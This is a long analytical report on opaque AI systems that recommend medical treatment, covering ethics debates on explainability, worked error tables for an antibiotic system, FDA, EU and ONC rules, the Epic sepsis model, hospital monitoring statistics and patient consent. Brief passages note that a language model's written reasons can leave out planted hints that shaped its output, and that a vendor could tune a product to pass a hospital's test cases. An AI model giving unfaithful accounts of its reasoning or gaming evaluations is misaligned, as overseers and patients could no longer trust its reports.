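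The main difficulty with their theory is deciding which patients the system has to be reliable for. The hospital's antibiotic system is right for 92% of all patients but only 70% of those with poor kidney function, and the theory doesn't specify which figure applies to the woman with the bladder infection. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability can differ between institutions, and the same reasoning extends to groups of patients. A doctor then has the least justification for believing the system when the patient is unusual. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

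*Believing in black boxes* (McCoy, Brenna and Chen, 2021) reaches a similar position from evidence-based medicine, which relies on the best available research to decide what works. It concludes that explanation matters only as a means to other goals, such as performance and trust. McCoy and colleagues warn against pursuing explanation without compromise and would prefer better methods of testing.

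Someone could accept this and still want an interpretable model, because interpretability is most valuable when testing can't show whether a recommendation is sound. If thousands of similar patients have taken part in tests, the results are probably more informative than any explanation. But when only a dozen patients share a rare combination of illnesses, the results provide little evidence, and reading the model may be the only way to discover that it treats one of those illnesses as harmless.

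Holm concludes that validation alone may be enough for some decisions, but not for those a doctor and patient make together, because the right choice also depends on the patient's values.

### Patients who would otherwise go without help

Refusing to use a system can also harm patients, especially where there is no doctor. In the NOHARM test, doing nothing was riskier than following even the worst system's advice. In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Da Silva considers people whose depression has not responded to treatment. If a well-tested tool had a record of finding treatments that helped them, Da Silva thinks a ban on the grounds that nobody understood how it worked would be untenable.

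This argument is strong if two factual claims are true. The first is that the patients have no better alternative. In many places the realistic alternative is a nurse with a written protocol or a telephone call to a specialist, and the system should have to do better than that. The second is that the system helps patients. The studies in Nairobi and Kano did not establish this, and people with little access to care need good evidence as much as anyone else.

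### Whether a simpler model would do as well

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build interpretable models from the start. Her position, including what Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report from her other work, comes to this:

1. Developers can often build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as the best opaque one.
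2. If two models are equally accurate, the interpretable one is safer, because people can find its faults and correct them.
3. So nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first showing that no interpretable model is as accurate.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and doubts that an opaque model is ever necessary for such decisions. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for not trying to build an interpretable model.

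The first premise is most plausible when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and blood pressure. According to Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy, because developers who understand their results can process the data better next time. The later pneumonia model gives this some support, since it was readable and still slightly outperformed two opaque methods.

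Da Silva points out that this is not guaranteed to happen for every problem. The premise is hardest to defend for language models, because no readable model can answer typed questions about almost any disease. Developers can still replace language models for narrow tasks. For example, a doctor may need only a short list of rules to choose an antibiotic for a bladder infection.

Rudin's conclusion is most useful as a rule about who has to provide the evidence. The vendor of the antibiotic system should have to name the best interpretable model it tried and report how many more errors that model made than its own system. Without this comparison, the hospital can't tell whether it gains anything by using a system it can't inspect.

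### Accuracy in tests and benefit in use

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue against London even assuming that opaque models are more accurate. A system helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output, and experts are especially likely to reject advice from a system that they find opaque or have seen make mistakes. A less accurate system that clinicians understand may therefore do more good.

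Suppose doctors err in 10% of cases without help, an opaque system in 8%, and an interpretable one in 8.5%. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque system for 40% of patients and the interpretable one for 90%, whether or not the advice is right. Among 10,000 patients, there would be 920 errors with the opaque system and 865 with the interpretable one.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard think opaque systems could bring substantial benefits, and that the risks may eventually fall enough to justify using them. But they argue that always putting accuracy first could itself be a lethal prejudice.

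Their argument depends on clinicians using interpretable systems better, and the evidence for this is weak. Explanations made little difference to how much advice changed intensive care doctors' prescriptions, though these explanations were added to an opaque system. Da Silva cites a study of models that were simple to begin with, in which people were no more likely to follow the models' advice when it would have helped them and became worse at correcting the models' serious mistakes.

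The gap between accuracy and benefit exists for interpretable models too. The best response is to compare what happens to patients when clinicians use each system. Without that comparison, neither London nor his critics can assume that their preferred system is better for patients.

### The duty to give reasons

A stricter argument starts from what a doctor owes a patient:

1. A doctor has to respect the patient as someone who makes her own decisions.
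2. To do this, he must be able to explain why he recommends a treatment.
3. If he simply follows an opaque system, he can't explain this.
4. So he should not simply follow one.

The argument allows a doctor to use the system as a prompt, as long as he can confirm the recommendation himself. Its supporters might also make an exception for a desperately ill patient with little to lose.

Durán and Jongsma would dispute the third premise. They argue that a doctor has to explain the suggested treatments and what they would mean for the patient, but not the algorithm. Doctors already answer for how they use MRI scanners without fully understanding how the machines work. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a scanner produces an image for the doctor to interpret, while the antibiotic system interprets the facts itself and recommends a treatment.

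A doctor who recommends nitrofurantoin can explain the choice by citing a guideline. He can't do this if an opaque system proposes an unusual combination of drugs that no trial has tested. Yet developers hope that such systems will discover treatments doctors would not have thought of. The duty to explain therefore most restricts the recommendations that could add most to medical knowledge. Such a recommendation could still be a good reason to run a trial.

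The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a political version of the argument, which Da Silva tries to refute. It relies on public reason, the idea that decisions affecting people's vital interests need reasons those people could accept, even if their values differ. Maclure therefore argues that organisations should have a legal duty to explain and justify algorithmic decisions. One objection is that people's reasoning is opaque too. Maclure replies that institutions such as courts compensate for this by requiring reasons and allowing appeals, and that nothing similar exists for opaque AI.

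Da Silva replies that medicine does have such institutions. Developers have to test many products in trials, regulators review their safety, and health services decide whether to pay for them. These bodies can give public reasons for allowing a system without explaining each of its outputs. Da Silva admits that some tools escape scrutiny and that standards are often too low, but sees this as a reason to improve the institutions. Da Silva limits the conclusion to "at least lower risk" opaque systems that have been rigorously tested.

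Da Silva also imagines a system that does well in many different populations and brings better long-term health than ordinary care, but a SHAP analysis gives a bizarre account of which facts influenced its recommendations. Da Silva would investigate further but keep the system on the market. That is reasonable only for a system that has been tested by following its recommendations and measuring the results. The asthma rule was also an odd finding in an accurate model, but those models had only predicted deaths under the usual care, and nobody had tested them in this way.

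Even excellent institutions mostly judge a system by its results for large groups. A regulator can have a good public reason to allow a system that harms a small group of patients, but that reason may not satisfy a patient in that group.

### Patients who gain and patients who lose

Suppose the hospital expects to treat 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are atypical because they have poor kidney function. Without the system, the hospital's doctors choose the wrong antibiotic for 10% of typical patients and 10% of atypical ones. To keep the numbers simple, assume that doctors always follow the system when they have it.

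| Policy | Errors in 9,500 typical patients | Errors in 500 atypical patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the system for nobody | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Use it for everyone | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Use it for typical patients only | 650 | 50 | 700 |

Using the system for everyone prevents 300 errors in the typical group but adds 100 in the atypical group, for a net reduction of 200. The last policy is clearly the best of the three because it has the fewest errors and neither group would do better under another policy.

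The hospital can follow that policy only if it knows which patients are atypical. Suppose instead that the system fails for 500 patients who share some feature that nobody has identified. The hospital sees only that errors fell from 1,000 to 800, the same total it would see if the system erred in 8% of every group. It therefore has to choose between the first two policies, and not knowing where the failures are results in 100 more errors.

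The hospital can switch the system off for people with poor kidney function without understanding how it works, because separate test results for that group are enough. Opacity matters when the tests have missed the group, since nobody can then find the fault by inspecting the model. An interpretable model can therefore be the better choice even if it is less accurate at first. For example, if it made 700 errors in typical patients and 150 in atypical ones, its total would be 850, compared with 800 for the opaque system. But if doctors could see that it ignored kidney function, they could switch it off for patients with poor kidney function and reduce the total to 750.

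A warning that only roughly identifies the atypical group can also help. Suppose the software flags a share *s* of the atypical patients and a share *f* of the typical ones, and doctors treat flagged patients without the system. If flagged patients have the same average error rates as the rest of their group, the total is:

errors = 800 − 100*s* + 300*f*

The warning reduces total errors only if the share of atypical patients it flags (*s*) is more than three times the share of typical patients it flags (*f*). If it flags 60% of atypical and 5% of typical patients, errors fall to 755. If it flags 60% and 30%, errors rise to 830 because too many typical patients lose the benefit of the system.

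### Three ways to judge the trade

If the hospital can't use the system selectively, it has to decide whether the benefit to some patients justifies the harm to others.

One answer is to choose the policy with the greatest total benefit. If all errors are equally harmful, the hospital should use the system for everyone, because that results in 800 errors instead of 1,000. But an error may do more damage to a patient who is already ill. If errors in atypical patients are *w* times as harmful as errors in typical patients, using the system is better only when 300 is greater than 100*w*. If *w* is more than 3, leaving the system off has the greater total benefit.

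Another answer is to give priority to the worst off. In the strictest form of this view, the hospital considers only the group with the highest risk of error. That risk is 10% without the system and 30% with it, so the hospital should not use it. In a milder form, the hospital gives extra weight to the atypical patients' interests, and it should still not use the system if that weight is more than three.

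Giving priority to the worst-off patients doesn't always favour leaving the system off. In a clinic where unaided care goes wrong for 40% of typical and atypical patients alike, the system would lower the risk to about 7% for typical patients and 30% for atypical ones. Leaving it off would then be worse for both groups.

A third approach is to consider whether the hospital could justify its policy to each patient, comparing individual claims one at a time instead of adding them up. With the system on, a typical patient's risk falls by about three percentage points, from 10% to 6.8%, while an atypical patient's rises by 20. An atypical patient therefore has a much stronger complaint against using the system than any typical patient has against leaving it off, even though typical patients outnumber atypical ones 19 to 1. If the hospital knows who is atypical, it can't justify using the system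 for everyone.

The answer changes if nobody can tell which patients are atypical. The hospital could then honestly tell every patient that, as far as anyone knew, the system lowered her risk from 10% to 8%, so each patient would have had a reason to agree beforehand.

The woman with the bladder infection might reply that her risk was really 30%, whatever the hospital believed. Her objection is serious if the hospital could have discovered the problem. A standard blood test measures kidney function, which is an obvious thing to check for a drug like nitrofurantoin. The hospital can use its ignorance as a defense only if it made a reasonable search, which includes checking results separately for groups that doctors would expect to differ. If no reasonable search would have found the reason the system failed, her complaint is weaker, though she may still be owed help and compensation.

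The net figures also include many individual gains and losses. If the system's errors are unrelated to the doctors' errors within each group, using the system prevents an error for 920 patients and causes one for 720 others. Of those 720, 585 are typical patients, so even a policy of using the system only for typical patients harms some people. The hospital can still justify that policy to them because each of them had a lower risk with the system than without it.

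### Conditions at different levels of risk

People who disagree about explanation could probably still agree on whether to use a system in many actual cases. The conditions for its use should depend on how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, whether doctors could reverse that harm, and whether they can check the recommendation without the system.

| Risk | Example | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|
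| Lower: mistakes are usually mild or reversible, and the doctor can check the advice | A first-choice antibiotic for a straightforward bladder infection | Good results in the kind of patients who will use it; the system is off for any group that it is known to fail; the doctor checks the advice against a guideline |
| Middle: mistakes could be serious, but there is usually time to notice and correct them | Changes to an older patient's long-term medicines | All of the above, plus separate results for groups named in advance, a comparison with the best interpretable model, and evidence that patients do at least as well with the system |
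| High: mistakes could kill or permanently injure, and little other evidence supports the advice | An unusual vasopressor dose in sepsis | All of the above that are possible, plus proof that no interpretable model does as well; use only in a trial, or for a patient with no good alternative, after a senior doctor has made a separate decision |

Supporters of opaque systems could accept these conditions because none requires an explanation of each output. The conditions mostly require test results, which London, Durán and Jongsma, and McCoy and colleagues all want. Rudin's supporters would get the comparison with an interpretable model in cases where mistakes are most serious. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard would get evidence about patients as well as about accuracy.

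People who believe doctors must always be able to explain their advice may still object to opaque systems at the middle level, especially if the guideline doesn't settle the matter. People who put accuracy first may object that comparisons and trials delay useful systems. Their objection is strongest where patients have little other care, so a trial there could begin earlier and give the system to half of the clinics first.

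The check against independent evidence is worth keeping even when a system supplies its own. Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* describes a case in which Watson for Oncology recommended a chemotherapy drug and cited a study showing that it worked. Doctors use that drug only when cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, and this patient's cancer had not. The study might have reassured a doctor who read only that the drug was effective, but checking which patients the drug was for would have revealed the mistake.

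The hospital should switch off the antibiotic system for patients with poor kidney function and could use it for the rest. If the hospital knew only that total errors would fall from 1,000 to 800, it should first ask the vendor for results by kidney function, age and pregnancy. If those results showed no problem, it could use the system for straightforward bladder infections, where a doctor can check the advice in a minute. It should not let the system choose treatment for sepsis on the same evidence.

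## Regulatory checks before use and monitoring afterwards

Often, no regulator has seen the results by kidney function that a hospital might ask a vendor for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, but Congress decided that some software that advises doctors does not count as one.

The FDA reviews a device's intended use, how it works and how it performed in tests. In the most common route, the maker has to show that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial with patients. FDA clearance is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than approval of a new drug.

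### The independent-review test

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software from the device rules if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency revised in January, sets them out. In outline:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments and monitors, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
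3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he doesn't rely primarily on the software when he treats a patient.

The last condition, the independent-review test, is the one that concerns opacity. If doctors can judge the advice for themselves, they act as the safeguard and the FDA doesn't need to.

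The guidance isn't binding, and makers may meet the test in other ways, but the FDA recommends that they tell doctors:

- which users and patients the product is for
- which facts about the patient it uses, and why they are relevant
- in plain language, how the developers built and tested it, on what data and with what results
- for each recommendation, the relevant facts about this patient, including any that are missing or unexpected.

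The FDA expects this however complex the software is and whether or not its workings are a trade secret. The guidance includes examples.

| Software | Device? | The FDA's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from named guidelines | No | The doctor sees how the patient's facts match the guideline and which facts are missing |
| Ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies | No | The doctor gets the full reports, the strength of each study and the studies closest to the patient |
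| Ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies | Yes | The doctor gets neither the full reports nor the closest studies, and no drug warnings |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram, having learned from 100,000 cases | Yes | The doctor can't see all the inputs, the details of the data, or the facts that influenced the advice most |
| Detects sepsis and raises an alarm | Yes | It gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the decision is urgent |

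The cancer and depression tools work in much the same way, but the FDA treats them differently because of what the doctor can see. The maker of the depression tool could apparently avoid the device rules by adding the reports, the closest studies and the warnings, without changing any rankings. The extra material would help a doctor who reads it, but it might not protect many patients, because clinicians in the antidepressant experiment did worse with wrong advice even when it came with an explanation.

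Software that names only one treatment is harder to classify. The FDA thinks a list of options supports a doctor's judgement, while a single specific treatment may direct it. But it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

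Because the woman with the bladder infection has more than one reasonable option, software that named only nitrofurantoin might count as a device, while software that listed it above trimethoprim might not. There is little evidence that a list is safer than a single recommendation. Physicians in a study by Sivaraman and colleagues were much more likely to choose a poor treatment when the system listed it as an option.

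Software for urgent decisions also fails the test, because a hurried doctor can't properly review the basis for the advice and is more likely to over-rely on it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't settled which decisions are "time critical". The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of time-critical software. Advice on a vasopressor dose for the next four hours probably counts too, but it's unclear whether advice on tomorrow's dose would.

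The test's main weakness is that it concerns what a doctor could review, and doctors often don't review it. On the simulated ward, doctors didn't spend significantly more time on the AI's explanations when its advice was unsafe. The test also does little about omissions, because they come with no basis to review.

### A language model that writes its own reasons

None of the FDA's examples is a chatbot, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address. Whether a language model's written reasons could satisfy the test depends on what "basis" means.

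It could mean the evidence supporting the recommendation. A retrieval tool might then pass if it linked nitrofurantoin to a current guideline and showed the woman's kidney result and allergies beside the guideline's criteria. Her doctor could check these without knowing how the model works.

It could also mean whatever determined the output. On that reading, written reasons alone are not enough, because they can leave out things that affected the output, such as the hints that Afolabi and colleagues planted.

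The FDA seems to want both supporting evidence and some insight into how the software reaches its advice. It asks for guidelines and studies, and it objects that users of the mammogram software can't learn which key variables influenced the advice. A cautious maker of a language model should therefore not assume that written reasons will meet the FDA's test.

Reviewing the basis for a recommendation also takes knowledge. A generalist can check advice about a bladder infection in a minute but may be unable to judge advice about a rare cancer drug, even with every study in front of him. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether software poses different risks when generalists use it instead of specialists. Many of the queries doctors send to OpenEvidence are of this kind.

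Conversational products pose another problem because the same product can list options in one answer and give what looks like a directive in the next. A doctor might ask for the usual antibiotics and get a list of three, then ask which one he should prescribe and get a drug, a dose and a duration. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA has recognised this drift towards directive advice.

General chatbots may fall outside the rules for a different reason. Software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for medical use, and a company that sells a general assistant can say it has no such intention. A doctor who types a patient's history into the assistant is then using software that the FDA hasn't reviewed, without the information that the guidance recommends.

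### The FDA's review of its approach

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments but does not change policy. Developers normally test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA says that for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

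According to Arnold & Porter's description of the paper, the FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Before sale, it might assess a product's competence somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. Standard tests would cover knowledge, safety and communication. Clinical confirmation would follow, which could be a trial, a review by clinicians, or "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real patients' data but nobody acts on its output. Shadow deployment would show how the system handles a hospital's actual records, but not how clinicians respond to its advice. In the NOHARM and Kano studies, much of the benefit was lost at that stage.

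The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stricter monitoring afterwards. The case for this is that no test before sale can cover everything doctors will type into the system. But the exchange protects patients only if monitoring can detect a problem reasonably soon, and detecting one that affects a small group of patients can take months or years.

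The FDA is also considering what should happen when a product changes. Makers can already agree on some future changes with the FDA and then make them without a new application. That is harder when a company builds its product on another company's language model, because an update to the model may change the product's advice without any decision by the seller. The FDA has suggested that developers of such models could voluntarily file confidential information for it to consult when reviewing products built on them.

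More than 500 comments arrived, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, because flaws in black boxes are hard to identify. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring burdens unrelated to a product's risk. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the official in charge has said the goal is formal guidance. None of this would apply to software that isn't a device.

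### Disclosure and discrimination rules in the United States

Until now, a hospital could get some of the missing information through its electronic records system. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and 99% of US hospitals reported having a certified one in 2024. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) describes rules that required certified systems to support "source attributes" for decision-support tools. For a tool based on a guideline, these included the citation and the developer. For a predictive tool, they included which patients the training data covered, whether race or sex was an input, and how the tool performed in external validation. People in the industry called this set of information a model card.

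Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that an ONC rule published on 28 October 2026 removes all the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026.

ONC argues that many certification requirements no longer encourage useful features and take developers' time away from innovation. It expects established features to survive because customers want them. That argument is reasonable for a feature such as recording family history, but weaker for model cards, because a vendor gains little by volunteering that its tool does badly in patients with poor kidney function. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

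Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, while a rural clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Makers that rely on the independent-review test also have a reason to describe their data and test results to doctors.

National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to check their continuing obligations under nondiscrimination laws. The main such law in health care is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which applies to hospitals and clinics that receive federal money. A 2024 rule under that section forbids them to use decision-support tools to discriminate on grounds of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics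 as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The model card was an easy way for a hospital to find out whether a system used race as an input. Without it, the hospital has to ask each vendor. An opaque system may also discriminate without using race, because a postcode or type of insurance can stand in for it. A hospital that takes its duty not to discriminate seriously should therefore compare error rates between groups, as it would for kidney function.

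### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers", meaning the companies that develop AI systems, and on deployers such as hospitals. Software that recommends treatments is normally a high-risk system under the Act, because EU device law already requires an independent body to assess it before sale. The provider of a high-risk system has to give deployers instructions that cover:

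- the system's intended purpose and known limitations
- its accuracy, how the provider measured it, and what is likely to reduce it
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients, and information about the data used to train and test it
- what information the system can provide to explain its output, if any
- how people should oversee it, and what changes the provider has planned.

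The provider doesn't have to explain every output. Most of the list is what a hospital needs for the checks on a particular patient. But a provider could use the words "where appropriate" to argue that figures for kidney function are unnecessary, so a hospital should still ask for them.

Deployers must follow the system's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and monitor the system. If they think it poses a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

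These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported that a law amending the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. The duties may change again before they start, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make medical devices largely subject to device law instead. Meanwhile, EU device law still requires makers to assemble clinical evidence and watch for problems after sale.

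Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Makers of much medical software can themselves declare that it meets the device rules. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has proposed moving much of this software into categories that need outside assessment. In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, with recommendations planned for 2026. Since June 2025, stricter rules in Great Britain have required makers to monitor devices on sale and report serious incidents.

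### Recalls and incident reports

Once a device is on sale, regulators learn about its faults mainly from recalls and incident reports. Researchers including Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The 6.3% is a share of products, so it can't show how often patients received wrong advice. A recall can be a small software correction, and one product may have served ten patients or a million. Many of the devices were also too new to have had much chance of a recall. Most AI devices analyse images, so the figure is poor evidence about treatment recommendations.

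Incident reports are even less informative. Boris Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database for reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports for more than 800 devices, and nearly all of the reports concerned fewer than five products. The other products may have been unusually safe, but more likely nobody was reporting their errors.

An error reaches the FDA's database only if somebody notices it, connects it with the software and files a report. Suppose clinicians notice 30% of a system's errors, suspect the software in 20% of those cases, and report 10% of their suspicions. Six of every 1,000 errors would then reach the regulator. Treatment errors are especially easy to miss, because a patient who gets worse on the wrong antibiotic looks much like a patient with an infection that is hard to treat. If software isn't legally a device, its maker has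 no duty to send the FDA device reports.

Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, write that incident reports suit sudden failures, but an AI system may deteriorate gradually as patients, data and working practices change. If errors rise from 10% to 12% and then to 15%, no single case looks like a new problem, so someone has to review ordinary cases to see the trend.

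### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known problem found this way involved a sepsis warning built into the records software of Epic, a large American company. Hundreds of hospitals used the warning. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis.

Epic had reported that its sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without in 76% to 83% of pairs, but in Michigan it did so in 63%. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with the condition.

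A later Michigan study suggested that such a model can look better than it is because it may partly be picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay, but 62% of the time when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, close to guessing, when they used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture.

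In 2022 Epic released an overhauled version of its sepsis model that changed the definition of when sepsis begins, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses one likely cause of the poor results, but a hospital still has to test the retrained model, using only scores produced before treatment started. The 2021 figures describe the old version and shouldn't count against the new one, but they remain a good reason not to take a vendor's accuracy figure on trust, however many hospitals use the product.

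### What to record and whom to review

A hospital can monitor an opaque system without understanding it, provided it keeps the right records. For each recommendation, it should log:

- the version of everything that can change the advice, including the underlying model, the maker's instructions to it and the documents it searches
- the exact input, including what was missing
- the full output
- what the clinician planned beforehand, if he recorded it, and what he did afterwards.

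If a hospital doesn't record which version of the software produced each recommendation, it can't tell whether errors rose because the software changed or because the patients did. It also needs a record of what the clinician did in each case to tell how many of the errors reached patients.

Specialists then review a random sample of all cases, because reviewing only complaints or rejected advice would miss the errors that everyone accepted. Each specialist should write down their own treatment plan before seeing the software's. Two specialists should review each case, because physicians often disagree about what counts as an error, as they did in the Nairobi study.

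The hospital should review a larger share of cases from the groups it is worried about, then adjust the overall error rate to account for this. Suppose 10 of its 200 patients a month have poor kidney function. Specialists review all 10 and find three errors, then review 40 of the other 190 and find three more. The raw error rate is 6 in 50, or 12%. But three errors in 40 cases is equivalent to about 14 in 190, so the rate for all patients is about 17 in 200, or 9%.

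### How long it takes to notice a problem

Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 10% in a group of patients and wants to know if it has doubled to 20%. It wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The usual approximation for the number of patients to review is:

*n* = [1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

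Here *p*₀ is the acceptable rate and *p*₁ the rate to detect. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With *p*₀ = 0.1 and *p*₁ = 0.2, the numerator is (0.493 + 0.337)², or 0.689. Dividing by 0.01 gives 68.9, so the hospital needs 69 patients. If it sees ten patients a month from a given group, that takes about seven months.

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Patients to review | Time at ten a month |
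|---|---|---|
| 15% | 253 | Just over two years |
| 20% | 69 | Seven months |
| 30% | 20 | Two months |

During those seven months, a system with an error rate of 20% would make about 14 errors in this group, seven more than the hospital had agreed to accept. If specialists reviewed only one case in five, the hospital would need nearly three years to collect enough cases to judge the system. If it kept logs for only the six months the AI Act requires, it could delete the earliest cases before it had enough.

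Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their reviews. Ten hospitals of this size would have 69 patients in about three weeks, which is a strong reason to make vendors collect the results. Each hospital should still check its own figures, because a fault in how one hospital records kidney function would barely show in the pooled data.

### When to suspend the system and when to test it again

The hospital should set its error limits before it switches the system on, and name someone with the authority to switch it off. For the group above, the limit could be 12 errors in 69 patients. A system with a true error rate of 10% has a 4% chance of reaching that limit, and one with a rate of 20% has a 75% chance. Lowering the limit to 11 raises these chances to 8% and 84%. If missing a problem would be worse than a false alarm, 11 is the better choice.

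If the 12th error comes after 40 patients, the hospital can suspend the system for that group at once instead of waiting for the 69th patient, because later cases can't lower the count. But a hospital that applies the rule to 20 separate groups has about a 56% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong, so it should choose the groups carefully and treat a suspension as the start of an investigation. The hospital should also suspend a type of recommendation after a single error that could have killed someone, while specialists investigate.

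Evidence about the old version of a model may not apply to an updated one. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, the hospital reviews only 30 patients in this group per version. With a false-alarm rate below 5%, it would have only a 39% chance of detecting a doubled error rate.

The hospital therefore needs a test it can run without waiting for patients. It can keep a set of, say, 200 past cases for which specialists have agreed on the answers, and run every new version on them before clinicians see it. Suppose the old version gets 20 cases wrong and the new one 18. The new version looks slightly better, but it may have corrected 11 old errors and introduced nine new ones. Specialists should read those nine. If five of them concern patients with poor kidney function, the hospital should not use the new version for that group, even though it makes fewer errors overall.

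Running each case several times helps separate a real change from a language model's ordinary variation between runs. The hospital should also repeat the test every week or so, even when no update is due, because another company may have changed the underlying model without telling the vendor. The cases have to stay secret from the vendor because it could otherwise tune the product to pass. Specialists have to revise the answers when guidelines change.

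## Telling the patient and obtaining consent

This testing and monitoring helps a patient choose a treatment only if somebody tells her the results. Before the woman with the bladder infection takes an antibiotic, her doctor needs her informed consent, meaning that she agrees voluntarily after learning enough to decide. If an opaque system recommended the drug, he could tell her four different things about the system.

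| Disclosure | Example | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That he used AI | "I checked this with a computer program." | Ask about it, or ask him to decide without it |
| What it recommended | "It suggested nitrofurantoin." | Find out whether he agrees |
| How reliable it is for patients like her | "It chose badly for 15 of 50 people with weak kidneys." | Decide how much its advice should count |
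| Why it gave this output | "It would have chosen another drug if your kidney result had been lower." | Correct a fact that is wrong or out of date |

A doctor can nearly always tell a patient that he used AI and what it recommended. He can tell her how reliable it is for her only if somebody has tested it on similar patients. With an opaque system, he often can't truthfully say why it gave this output, and repeating the system's own explanation may mislead her.

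Some ethicists want doctors to tell patients much more. In *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025) ask doctors to explain why they use AI, how it works, its biases, what data it collects, who receives that data and how the hospital protects it. In a short appointment, this could easily take time away from discussing the drug's side effects. The review also concedes that there is no precedent for asking patients' permission before using a technology to diagnose or treat them. Doctors consult textbooks without asking, but AI differs in that it proposes a drug for a particular patient, and doctors usually have a better idea of where a textbook is weak.

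### Does consent require knowing how the system works?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI has to be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. On consent, the case against requiring explanations is roughly this:

1. To consent to a treatment, a patient has to understand its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives.
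2. She has never had to understand the mechanism. Doctors prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons, and the leaflet in the box lists side effects without teaching pharmacology.
3. So she can consent to a treatment that an opaque system recommended, as long as she understands the benefits, risks and alternatives.

People usually reply that a patient can't weigh a bare probability. One paper quoted in the review argues that when a system's probabilities turn into prescriptions, they replace the patient's values. It also argues that doctor and patient both need to know which facts counted most.

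Suppose the system estimates a 91% chance of a good result with nitrofurantoin and 84% with last year's drug. If "a good result" means that the infection clears within a week, the estimates don't account for nausea. A woman who felt sick on nitrofurantoin before, and who starts a new job on Monday, might sensibly choose last year's drug. She would also want to know whether the 91% estimate was based on people with healthy kidneys.

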